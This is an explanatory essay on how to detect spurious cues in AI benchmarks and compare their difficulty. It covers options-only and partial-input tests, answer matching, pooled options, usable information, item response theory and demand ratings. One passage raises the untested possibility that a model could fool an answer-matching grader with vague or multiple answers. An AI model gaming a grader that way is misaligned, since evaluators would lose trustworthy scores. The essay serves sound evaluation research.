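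The prompted score is the better guide for models that have never trained on the benchmark or on similar machine-written options. The trained score shows what a model could gain if its developers trained it on such material, perhaps without knowing it.

Prompting alone is a risky way to check a repaired benchmark, because a model trained on the answer options may learn a pattern that a prompted model misses. Chizhov and colleagues (2025) reached up to 70% on HellaSwag by prompting models without the question, and built GoldenSwag to lower such scores. Prompted models did do worse on it, but a trained probe gets 93%. *SUREON* used both prompting and training for this reason.

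### A low score doesn't show that cues are absent

Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on the options alone. On MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2, it did about as well as Qwen3-4B. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it failed to fit even its training items and scored no better than a model that always picks the same letter. Anyone who had run only DeBERTa would have wrongly concluded that MMLU-Pro's options contain no clues to the answer. A tester should therefore check that the model can fit its training items before drawing conclusions from a low score.

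One probe can only set a lower bound on how well correct options can be told from wrong ones. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between a text's probability among correct options and its probability among wrong ones. Given one option that is equally likely to be right or wrong, the best possible classifier labels it correctly with probability (1 + distance)/2. Nobody can compute this distance for real language, so a better probe may always separate the options more accurately.

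Even a perfect probe can miss a cue that is visible only in the complete item. Suppose every premise and hypothesis in an NLI dataset starts with "Today" or "Yesterday", and the label is entailment when the two words match and contradiction when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither sentence predicts the label on its own, but a model given both can score 100% by comparing their first words.

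Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with this property and looked for similar patterns in SNLI. They took the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, which researchers had treated as the hard, cue-free part of the benchmark. When they also gave the model some trivial patterns from the premise, it solved 15% of these items. The number of words shared by the premise and hypothesis, which BERT and RoBERTa both exploited on MNLI, is another such cue that a hypothesis-only test could not have revealed.

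### A high score doesn't show that models take the shortcut

Even when part of an item is enough to answer it, a model that sees the whole item may still do the intended task. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, edited premises to make 600 test items and found that RoBERTa could respond to the edits, even though the hypotheses in its training data contained many cues to the answer.

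Language models that reason complicate these tests further. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (school science questions). All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting a model reason before answering raised its options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason made its reasoning much longer but raised its accuracy only slightly.

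They then read 180 of the reasoning texts from ARC, half from correct guesses and half from wrong ones, and sorted the strategies:

- recalling facts about an option
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- noticing what options have in common
- guessing the missing question and answering it
- following a shallow cue, for instance picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

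Only the shallow cues are unrelated to what the test was meant to measure, and models used them less when they guessed correctly than when they guessed wrongly. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and then chose the correct answer, its reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, its reconstruction matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

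A student who knows a lot of science can beat chance on a science test with the questions removed, and that is not very troubling. But the evidence has two weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, although these texts passed three standard consistency checks. A model that saw the benchmark in training might also reconstruct a question from memory. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, though no reconstruction repeated the original word for word.

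They also show how to confirm that a model is using a shallow cue, by changing an answer option. In one ARC item, the question is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because the other options belong in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

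### Separating shallow guesses from informed ones

BenchMarker, a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice benchmarks, makes this distinction automatically. Three language models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. The toolkit flags an item as having a shortcut if the majority vote is correct but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. GPT-5 judges whether the two questions match, and its verdicts agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation sample.

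Balepur and colleagues used it to audit up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts once the matching questions were taken out. The figures for the two pairs of benchmarks discussed above were:

| Benchmark | Items with a shortcut | Mean accuracy of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12% | 79% |
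| MMLU-Pro | 12% | 63% |
| HellaSwag | 31% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 34% | 84% |

By this measure, MMLU-Pro has no more shortcuts than MMLU. But the shares are not corrected for chance, so a lucky guess counts as a shortcut when the model has the wrong question in mind. If three models guess independently, at least two of them are right 15.6% of the time with four options and 2.8% of the time with ten. Luck could therefore account for all of MMLU's 12%, but for only about a quarter of MMLU-Pro's share, unless the models tend to make the same guesses. Even then, MMLU probably has fewer shortcuts than MMLU-Pro after correcting for chance.

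TruthfulQA's fall from 83% to 6% also calls for some caution, because the toolkit found 47% of the benchmark's items online. A model that has memorized an item can supply the right question, and the item is then counted as free of shortcuts.

The flagged items seem to have little effect on the final scores. The ten models averaged 77% both on items with a shortcut and on items without one, and removing the flagged items left the models' ranking unchanged. Removing badly written items had a larger effect, moving some models by up to two places.

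Some of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty may come from flawed items. The toolkit flagged 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items as having an implausible wrong option, and 10% and 22% as having more than one correct option. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the machine-written wrong options is "does not change", so a model that picks it loses a point for a correct answer.

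### What models gain from seeing the options

An options-only test leaves out the situation that matters in practice, in which the model has both the question and the options. Raman and colleagues compared accuracy with options, A_MC, with accuracy when the same model writes its own answer, A_FT. They defined exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

E is the model's accuracy with the options shown minus the accuracy expected if it chose correctly on the questions it can answer without them and guessed at random on the rest. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options. Guessing on the other 40% would add 10 points on average, for an expected accuracy of 70%. If the model actually gets 90% with the options shown, E is 0.20.

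Across 15 benchmarks, models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Reasoning models generally had the highest E. They sometimes worked out an answer, found that it wasn't among the options and chose the closest one, but this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

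I think "exploitation" is too strong a word for E. E includes sound methods, such as substituting each option into an equation to see which fits. It also includes grading errors, because a fixed program marked the written answers and could reject a correct one in an unexpected form. E is better read as an upper limit on what models gain from spurious cues in the options.

Two changes to the format reduced the gain. In the first, the model reasons about the question before it sees any options, then must choose one without further reasoning. Scores from this format tracked free-form performance well. This format doesn't work for models that always reason before answering, because they reason again about the options.

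The second change replaces one option in every item with a statement that no other option is correct. In four-option tests, this statement is the right answer a quarter of the time. When models saw only the options, this change cut the lead of reasoning models over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the drop occurred because the reasoning models often treated the items as trick questions and chose the new option 56% of the time.

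### Grading free-form answers

As a remedy, Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model sees the question without any options and writes its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, then decides whether this answer means the same as the official one. The matcher doesn't have to know the subject, so its task is easier than that of a judge that has no official answer to compare with.

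They first tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check written answers reliably. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program, item by item, using Scott's π:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the two verdicts agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given the overall rate of "correct" verdicts. Like chance-corrected accuracy, π is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

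| How the answer is graded | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| The option that the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge, without the official answer | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a matcher | 0.98 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a matcher | 0.97 |

For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were items that the model got right with the options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the matcher's 52%, but the two methods often disagreed about which items the model got right.

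No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses for each benchmark by hand. They kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. On these questions, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other.

The format also changed how models rank. Among 17 models, small commercial ones such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their own answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond dropped by over 20% across models, and the best of them reached only 60%. (Stronger models have come out since.)

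The models that fell in the ranking may not have relied on spurious cues. Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, even on a test with no such cues, and models may differ in how well they do each. Someone choosing a model to answer open questions should still prefer the free-form ranking, because it is based on the task the model will perform.

Free-form grading costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer answers when they have options to consider. Its main drawback is the loss of questions. Filtering removed more than half of the items and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) lists four kinds of question that can't be converted: those that refer to the options, sentences to complete, matters of opinion, and questions with several right answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could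 fool the matcher, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a high score only on free-form answers would raise suspicion.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options but make elimination harder. They take several questions about the same passage, image or topic, put all their options into one shuffled list, and ask the model to assign a different option to each question. With N questions and M options in the list, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is (M − N)!/M!. For five questions with four options each, that is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the same questions are asked separately.

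Pooling should also weaken cues in the options. If the correct answer is always the longest, a guesser can answer every question in an ordinary test by picking the longest option. If the options from five questions are pooled, the same guesser finds five long options and still has to match them to the questions.

A model that recognises the right answer should score the same in both formats, as long as no other option in the pool also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the drop in accuracy "elimination credit", meaning the points a model had gained in ordinary multiple choice by ruling out options. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the drop ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Some models also changed rank, such as InternVL3-8B, which fell from fourth to last of nine on MMMU-Pro.

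The longer and more complicated prompt could also have caused the drop. To check, Eltahir and colleagues kept the format but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then scored at least as high on QuALITY as in the ordinary test, so the format alone does not lower scores at this length.

Some of a model's score comes from lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.4% on the ordinary four-option QuALITY items, which is what it would get if it knew 60.5% of the answers and guessed the rest. With 20 options, it would then score 62.5%, a loss of 8 points. It actually scored 46.7%, a loss of 24 points. Fewer lucky guesses would therefore account for about a third of the loss, and the rest reflects how easily the added options misled it.

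All the models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. An ambiguity check flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions because another option in the pool might also be correct.

Pooling the answer options also doesn't stop a model from answering questions without using the passage. When the experimenters removed the passages from QuALITY, accuracy fell by 56% in the ordinary format and by 49% in the pooled one. On RACE, a set of school reading tests, it fell by 43% and 37%, respectively.

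## Comparing the difficulty of successive benchmarks

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark and 75% on its successor, after correction for chance. The intended task may be harder in the new items, or the writers may have removed cues that accounted for the 15-point drop. A partial-input test measures the cues but not the difficulty of the task itself. Researchers have compared difficulty across benchmarks by measuring usable information, applying item response theory and rating what each question requires. Removing a cue affects the results of these methods very differently.

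### Why accuracy and the human gap don't measure difficulty

Accuracy works well enough for ranking models on one benchmark, but it is harder to compare across benchmarks because it also depends on how many possible answers there are and how common each one is. If 70% of the items have the same label, a model can score 70% without using its input. Accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence. On a three-way choice, a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.40 can get the same score as one that gives it 0.99.

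Many researchers judge a benchmark's difficulty by the gap between the best model's performance and human performance. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) object in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that this gap gives little idea of which items are hard or why.

The gap between model and human scores can also be badly misleading. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) lists RoBERTa's score for 29 datasets and a human score for 22 of them. NewsQA, a set of reading questions about news articles, is the easiest of the 22 when judged by the gap, since RoBERTa scored 57.8% and people 46.5%. Yet about 16% of its questions were failed by every model in the study, and the statistical analysis placed it among the hardest datasets. The low human score may come from the marking, since NewsQA requires an exact match with the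 official answer, and a sensible answer with one extra word is marked wrong. The list has no human score for SNLI or ANLI.

### Usable information

In classical information theory, the information that an input contains about an answer is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the answer for a predictor with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with this assumption using coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The coded text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computing power could decode it. But any real reader learns far more from the plain text.

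They solve this by restricting the predictor to a family of models, V. For example, V could contain every model that researchers can get by fine-tuning BERT (training it further on new data). The definitions use the loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the official answer. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 2 bits when p is 1/4.

- H(Y) = the lowest average loss that a model in V can reach without seeing the input
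- H(Y | X) = the lowest average loss that a model in V can reach with the input
- usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

A model that sees no input does best on three equally common labels by giving each a probability of 1/3. Its loss is then log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which is also the most usable information such a dataset can contain. If the input is independent of the label, the usable information is 0, however common the most frequent label is.

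Ethayarajh and colleagues used this as a measure of difficulty. The more usable information a dataset contains, the easier it is for that family of models. They also defined a value for each item, pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI = log₂ p(official answer, given the input) − log₂ p(official answer, without the input)

If the input raises the probability of the right label from 1/3 to 0.90, the item's PVI is log₂ 2.7, or 1.43 bits. If the input instead lowers the probability to 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits. The dataset's usable information is the average PVI of its items.

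Estimating it takes two rounds of training:

1. Choose a model family, and use the same one for every benchmark in the comparison.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the training items and their official answers.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on the same answers, with every input replaced by an empty string. This copy can learn only how common each answer is.
4. For each held-out item, record the probability that each copy gives to the official answer, and compute the PVI.
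5. Average the PVIs.

The estimate of usable information is more sensitive to overtraining than accuracy is. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested four models on SNLI. After ten passes through the training data, usable information on the test set had dropped to its lowest point for all four, while accuracy had barely declined. A tester should therefore stop training when the held-out loss stops falling.

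Small benchmarks give unreliable estimates. Xu and colleagues derived a limit on the error that typically shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so halving the limit takes about four times as many items. The limit is also looser for more complex model families. Researchers can check an estimate by repeating it with less training data. On SNLI, 80% of the training data gave about the same result as all of it, so more data would probably not have changed the estimate.

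### What the measure found in SNLI and other datasets

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on altered versions of SNLI to see which parts of the input contain information about the label. The last column below is the mean across the three labels, which are about equally common in SNLI.

| What BERT saw | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.187 |
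| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.113 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.297 |

(Figures are average PVIs in bits.)

The hypothesis alone supplies 48% of the information that BERT can use. Shuffling the words removes only 0.07 bits, so BERT does almost as well without word order. This is worrying for a test of sentence understanding, though readers could also reconstruct many short captions from their shuffled words.

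MNLI contains less BERT-usable information than SNLI, so it is harder for BERT. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected this because MNLI covers more genres. But they measured the usable information in the whole input, so their comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from MNLI's weaker cues.

A third dataset, CoLA, in which the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, contained even less usable information. Part of the difference may come from the number of labels. A dataset with two labels can contain at most 1 bit, so a model could answer every CoLA item correctly and still extract less information than BERT does from SNLI. When the label sets differ, it is safer to also compare the remaining loss, H(Y | X).

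The PVIs of single items are fairly stable. On SNLI, PVIs from different models had correlations above 0.80, and those from four training runs of BERT had correlations of 0.88 to 0.90. On CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. SNLI items on which annotators agreed more also had higher PVIs on average.

The lowest PVIs can reveal wrong labels. One SNLI premise describes a woman laughing, and the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing" is wrongly labeled entailment. The item's PVI is −7.9 bits, which means that BERT correctly gave the official label a low probability, roughly 1 in 700. Rereading the items with the lowest PVIs before comparing totals is useful because a successor with more such errors contains less usable information and therefore looks harder.

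Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for single-word cues by deleting a word from the items that contained it and measuring how much BERT's loss rose. In SNLI's contradictions, the largest rises came from deleting "Nobody" (7.3 bits), "not" (4.9) and "no" (4.5), and "cat" was also in the top ten. Some of these words are also ones that Gururangan and colleagues found by counting. The rise for "cat" is better evidence of a spurious cue than the rise for "not", because a model that does the task should also lose confidence in the old label when "not" is deleted.

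### Separating a lost cue from a harder task

Consider an invented pair of NLI benchmarks, each with three equally common labels. A tester trains the same kind of model on each benchmark, once with the full input and once with the hypothesis alone, and gets these average losses:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without any input | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Loss with the hypothesis alone | 1.00 | 1.40 |
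| Loss with the full input | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Total usable information | 1.185 | 0.785 |
| Usable information in the hypothesis | 0.585 | 0.185 |
| What the premise adds | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The total falls by 0.40 bits, so the new benchmark is harder for this model. The information in the hypothesis also falls by 0.40 bits, while the premise adds 0.60 bits on both benchmarks. All the added difficulty therefore comes from the weaker cue in the hypothesis. If the loss with the hypothesis alone had stayed at 1.00, the premise would have added only 0.20 bits on the new benchmark, and the whole drop would have come from the model gaining less by comparing the two sentences.

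What the premise adds is an example of conditional usable information, meaning the information that one part of the input provides beyond another part. For a part X and a part B that the model already has:

conditional usable information = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B and X)

*Conditional probing* (2021) explains why both models in this subtraction have to see B. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone provides 0.570 bits and both sentences together provide 1.187, so the premise adds about 0.62 bits for a model that also has the hypothesis. The premise alone provides 0.00 bits, so measuring each sentence separately and subtracting the hypothesis's result from the premise's would suggest that the premise is worth −0.57 bits.

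Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional measure to a dataset of posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text contained 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words contained 0.490 bits. To test whether these words merely reflected negative sentiment, they measured how much information the words added to a sentiment score. The words added 0.482 bits, so sentiment explained almost none of their predictive power.

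Two benchmarks can require different inferences even if the premise adds the same number of bits on both. A model that solved every item in the example would have a loss of 0 with the full input, so the premise would add 1.00 bit on the old benchmark and 1.40 bits on the new one, where the cues are weaker. A model that can do the task should therefore gain more from the premise on the new benchmark, but the model in the example gains no more than before. Either it can't do the inference on items that could previously be solved from the cues, or the new items are inherently harder. Someone who knows the task has to read a sample of items to decide which explanation is right.

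These figures hold only for one family of models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a representation that encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form. It may contain a great deal of information but very little that a linear model can use. Similarly, a weak model may miss cues in the hypothesis that a stronger one would find, and the premise's share is then a poor guide to how the stronger model would do. Repeating the comparison with a second, stronger family shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of family.

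The method also needs models that outsiders can train and whose probabilities they can read, which excludes many commercial systems. It doesn't yet extend to free-form answers, where the number of possible texts is unlimited. Ethayarajh and colleagues left that case to future work.

### Item response theory

Item response theory needs only a record of which items each model got right, so it also works for closed models. It comes from educational testing, where students may take different exams. *Item Response Theory* (2021), an overview of the field, contrasts it with the classical approach of comparing total scores, which suits students who answer the same questions but may fail when they answer different ones.

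In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty and 27% of the time if it is one unit below. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

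This search can put two benchmarks on one scale only if some models were tested on both. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Suppose one group of models was tested on the old benchmark and a completely different group on the new one. Adding 3 to every ability in the second group and to every difficulty in the new benchmark would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't be used to tell whether the new benchmark is harder or its models are weaker.

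Testing the same model on both benchmarks removes this freedom. If the model gets 73% on typical items from the old benchmark and 27% on typical items from the new one, and a = 1 for both, the new items are two units harder. In practice, a comparison needs several shared models, because any one may be unusually good at one of the benchmarks.

Vania and colleagues applied this to 29 language datasets. They took 18 models, trained them on each dataset and saved five versions of each, most of them from before the training was complete. This gave 90 sets of answers from test-takers of very different strength. They used a three-parameter formula, which adds a minimum probability c for models that guess:

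P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank (a small inference dataset) were the easiest of the datasets that ask for a label, while most ANLI items were relatively hard. This matches the order in which researchers built the three main NLI benchmarks, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. But the models tested were from the same generation as those ANLI's writers set out to fool, so some of ANLI's estimated difficulty may come from selecting items that fooled such models.

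The hardest and easiest items show that these difficulties don't measure the demands of the intended task alone. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Vania and colleagues found that the 20 hardest items all had the answer "false", the rarer answer, while 19 of the 20 easiest had the answer "true". A weak model that always answers "true" gets only the "true" items right, so the formula rates those as easy and the "false" items as hard. The 20 easiest items in MNLI all had the answer "neutral".

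Vania and colleagues found the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task moderately difficult and concluded that it can still challenge models despite its known cues. But when Niven and Kao balanced those cues, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. The difficulty estimate may therefore reflect how hard it is to combine many weak cues rather than to follow an argument. Vania and colleagues say they did not check whether the datasets test the intended skills.

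### Four parameters and flawed items

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Lost in Benchmarks?*, 2025) extended the analysis to large language models. They used the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their formula has a fourth parameter, feasibility, which caps the probability of success, even for a very able model. They used neural networks to estimate all the parameters.

Ranked by average difficulty, the benchmarks came out in this order, from hardest to easiest:

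1. TheoremQA (applying theorems)
2. Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions)
3. GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science)
4. MATH (competition problems)
5. MBPP (short programs)
6. BBH (mixed reasoning tasks)
7. HumanEval (programming)
8. GSM8K (school mathematics)
9. MMLU (exam questions)
10. HellaSwag (continuing a text)
11. ARC-Challenge (school science)

Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Even the hardest questions were therefore too easy to separate the best models of the time, and stronger models have appeared since.

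The estimates for single items are less certain than the ranking. Each item's four parameters are estimated from only 12 right-or-wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues checked their stability by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the items, and the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But they used the same 12 models every time, so they didn't test whether the difficulties would change with different models.

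The extra parameters are also hard to interpret. ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU had high guessing rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the multiple-choice format. They treat unusually high rates on single items as a sign of possible contamination, but a spurious cue would also raise the rate, because it too lets weak models succeed. Feasibility is ambiguous as well. If all 12 models fail an item, it may be flawed or just very hard, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

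In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write nearly 17,000 test items and then checked which were usable. The models that wrote more unusable items also tended to write items that were worse at separating strong test-takers from weak ones (correlation about −0.62). Zheng, Luo and colleagues suggest that many machine-written tests seem hard because their items are ambiguous or invalid. This is plausible, but the correlation comes from just six writer models. Without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures, it would be about −0.15.

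### Putting whole benchmarks on one scale

Many benchmarks publish only average scores, and item response theory in its usual form needs the answers to single items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by treating each benchmark as if it were one large item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that reflects how much the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To ensure enough overlap, they dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

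On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. New benchmarks also became harder, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. With a slope of 1, a score of 1% puts a benchmark 4.6 units above the model, and a score of 3% puts it 3.5 units above. That two-point difference in accuracy changes the estimated difficulty by more than a whole unit, whereas the difference between 50% and 52% would change it by only 0.08. Ho and colleagues think their figures for new benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason. The estimated difficulty of a successor benchmark can therefore fall as better models take it, even though its items stay the same.

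Guessing also distorts the comparison. The formula lets scores fall to 0, but a model that guesses among four options gets 25%. With a slope of 1, that score corresponds to a model 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty. With ten options, guessing gets 10%, or 2.2 units below. When models are very weak, going from four options to ten can therefore make a benchmark look about 1.1 units harder, even if the questions are the same. Using chance-corrected scores in the formula avoids this.

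The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Its predicted scores fit the real ones fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. But some models are better at particular kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a successor tests a somewhat different skill from the old benchmark, its estimated difficulty will depend on which companies' models were tested on both.

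Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of this work took place, uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a different unit and zero point. Epoch updates the index as new results come in. It is useful for comparing models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But because Epoch builds the index from benchmark scores, any cues, wrong labels or contamination that affected those scores also affect the index.

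### Why a cue looks like an easier benchmark

The formulas of item response theory have no term for how a model found the answer. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, and a model has an ability of 1. If the model does the intended task, it scores 1 / (1 + e), or 26.9%.

Suppose a cue gives away the answer to 30% of the items. The model gets all of these right and 26.9% of the rest, so its score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.269, or 48.8%. With the ability fixed at 1, the formula gives this score only if the difficulty is 1.05. The cue has made the benchmark look about one unit easier, although the task is the same.

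This is a large error. If the benchmark has the same slope as WinoGrande, one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is nearly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who built a successor without the cue would see the difficulty rise by one unit and might conclude that the new items require much better reasoning.

The size of the error depends on which models take the test. The true difficulty is 2 in every row below.

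| Ability of the model | Score without the cue | Score with the cue | Apparent difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.7% | 33.3% | −0.31 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 48.8% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 81.2% | 1.54 |

Adding a guessing parameter helps only if every model exploits the cue on the same share of items. The scores then follow the three-parameter formula with c = 0.30, and a good fit would recover the true difficulty. But stronger models often find more cues than weaker ones, as RoBERTa did in MNLI's hypotheses, and the estimate of a model's ability then includes its skill at finding cues.

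A tester who has also run a partial-input test can at least estimate how large the error might be. Suppose a trained probe suggests that cues reveal the answers to 30% of the items, and a model with a known ability of 1 scores 48.8%. If the model never uses the cues, its score needs no correction, and the difficulty is 1.05. If it always uses them, its score on the other items is (0.488 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 26.9%, and the difficulty is 2. The tester can report the range from 1.05 to 2 instead of a single figure. If the ranges for the old and new benchmarks overlap, the tester can't tell from the scores which one has the harder task. The range is approximate because a probe may miss cues, and the benchmarks used to measure the model's ability may have cues of their own.

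### Rating what each question demands

Usable information and item response theory both infer difficulty from how models perform. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead derives it from the questions themselves. Its method, ADeLe, uses a set of scales, each measuring one kind of demand that a question can place on a model. A language model rates every question on each scale, using a written rubric that describes the levels.

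The average ratings form a demand profile for each benchmark. Researchers can also profile a model's abilities by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of a demand. They can then train a separate predictor, called an assessor, to forecast from an item's ratings whether a particular model will answer it correctly.

For someone comparing a benchmark with its successor, the main advantage is that a profile shows *what kind* of difficulty has increased. Here is an invented example for two NLI benchmarks, with ratings from 0 to 5:

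| Demand | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Background knowledge | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Keeping track of a long text | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The new benchmark is harder, but hardly any of the added difficulty is in inference, the skill both benchmarks are supposed to test. A model that improves on the new benchmark may simply have learned more facts or become better at reading long passages. A single difficulty score would not show where the added difficulty comes from. ANLI, whose premises are paragraphs long, is a realistic case for checking this.

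If models exploit a cue, the item's usable information rises and its estimated difficulty falls, but its rating stays the same as long as the rater follows the rubric. In the bicycle example, the rater judges what it takes to compare the hypothesis with the premise, which doesn't depend on how often "never" goes with each label elsewhere in the dataset.

Comparing items' ratings with models' results can help find suspicious items. If an item has high ratings but even weak models get it right, it may contain a cue, or the models may have seen it in training. If an item has low ratings but strong models fail on it, the official answer may be wrong. A person needs to read each of these items, since the rating could also be wrong. A language model could rate a question too high because its wording is long or technical, and the rubrics may leave out the demand that matters. Before relying on a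 profile, a tester should have people rate a sample of items from both benchmarks and check that their ratings agree with the model's about equally well on both. If the model overrates only the new benchmark's items, the profile will show an increase in difficulty that isn't there.

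## The Data Quality Index, computed from a dataset's text

The Data Quality Index (DQI) can be computed with only a dataset's text, its labels and a program that estimates how similar two words or sentences are. Unlike partial-input tests and most measures of difficulty, it does not require models to attempt the items. Mishra and colleagues designed it so that a higher value would mean fewer spurious cues and better generalisation by models trained on the data.

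They objected that existing methods make a yes-or-no decision about each item. Adversarial filtering deletes the examples a classifier finds easiest to predict and keeps the rest. A procedure like ANLI's accepts a hypothesis only if it fools the current model. Deleting items wastes the money spent on writing them, and the writers are likely to repeat their mistakes because they never learn what was wrong. A graded score could show a writer which property of an item is flawed, and how badly, before the item enters the dataset.

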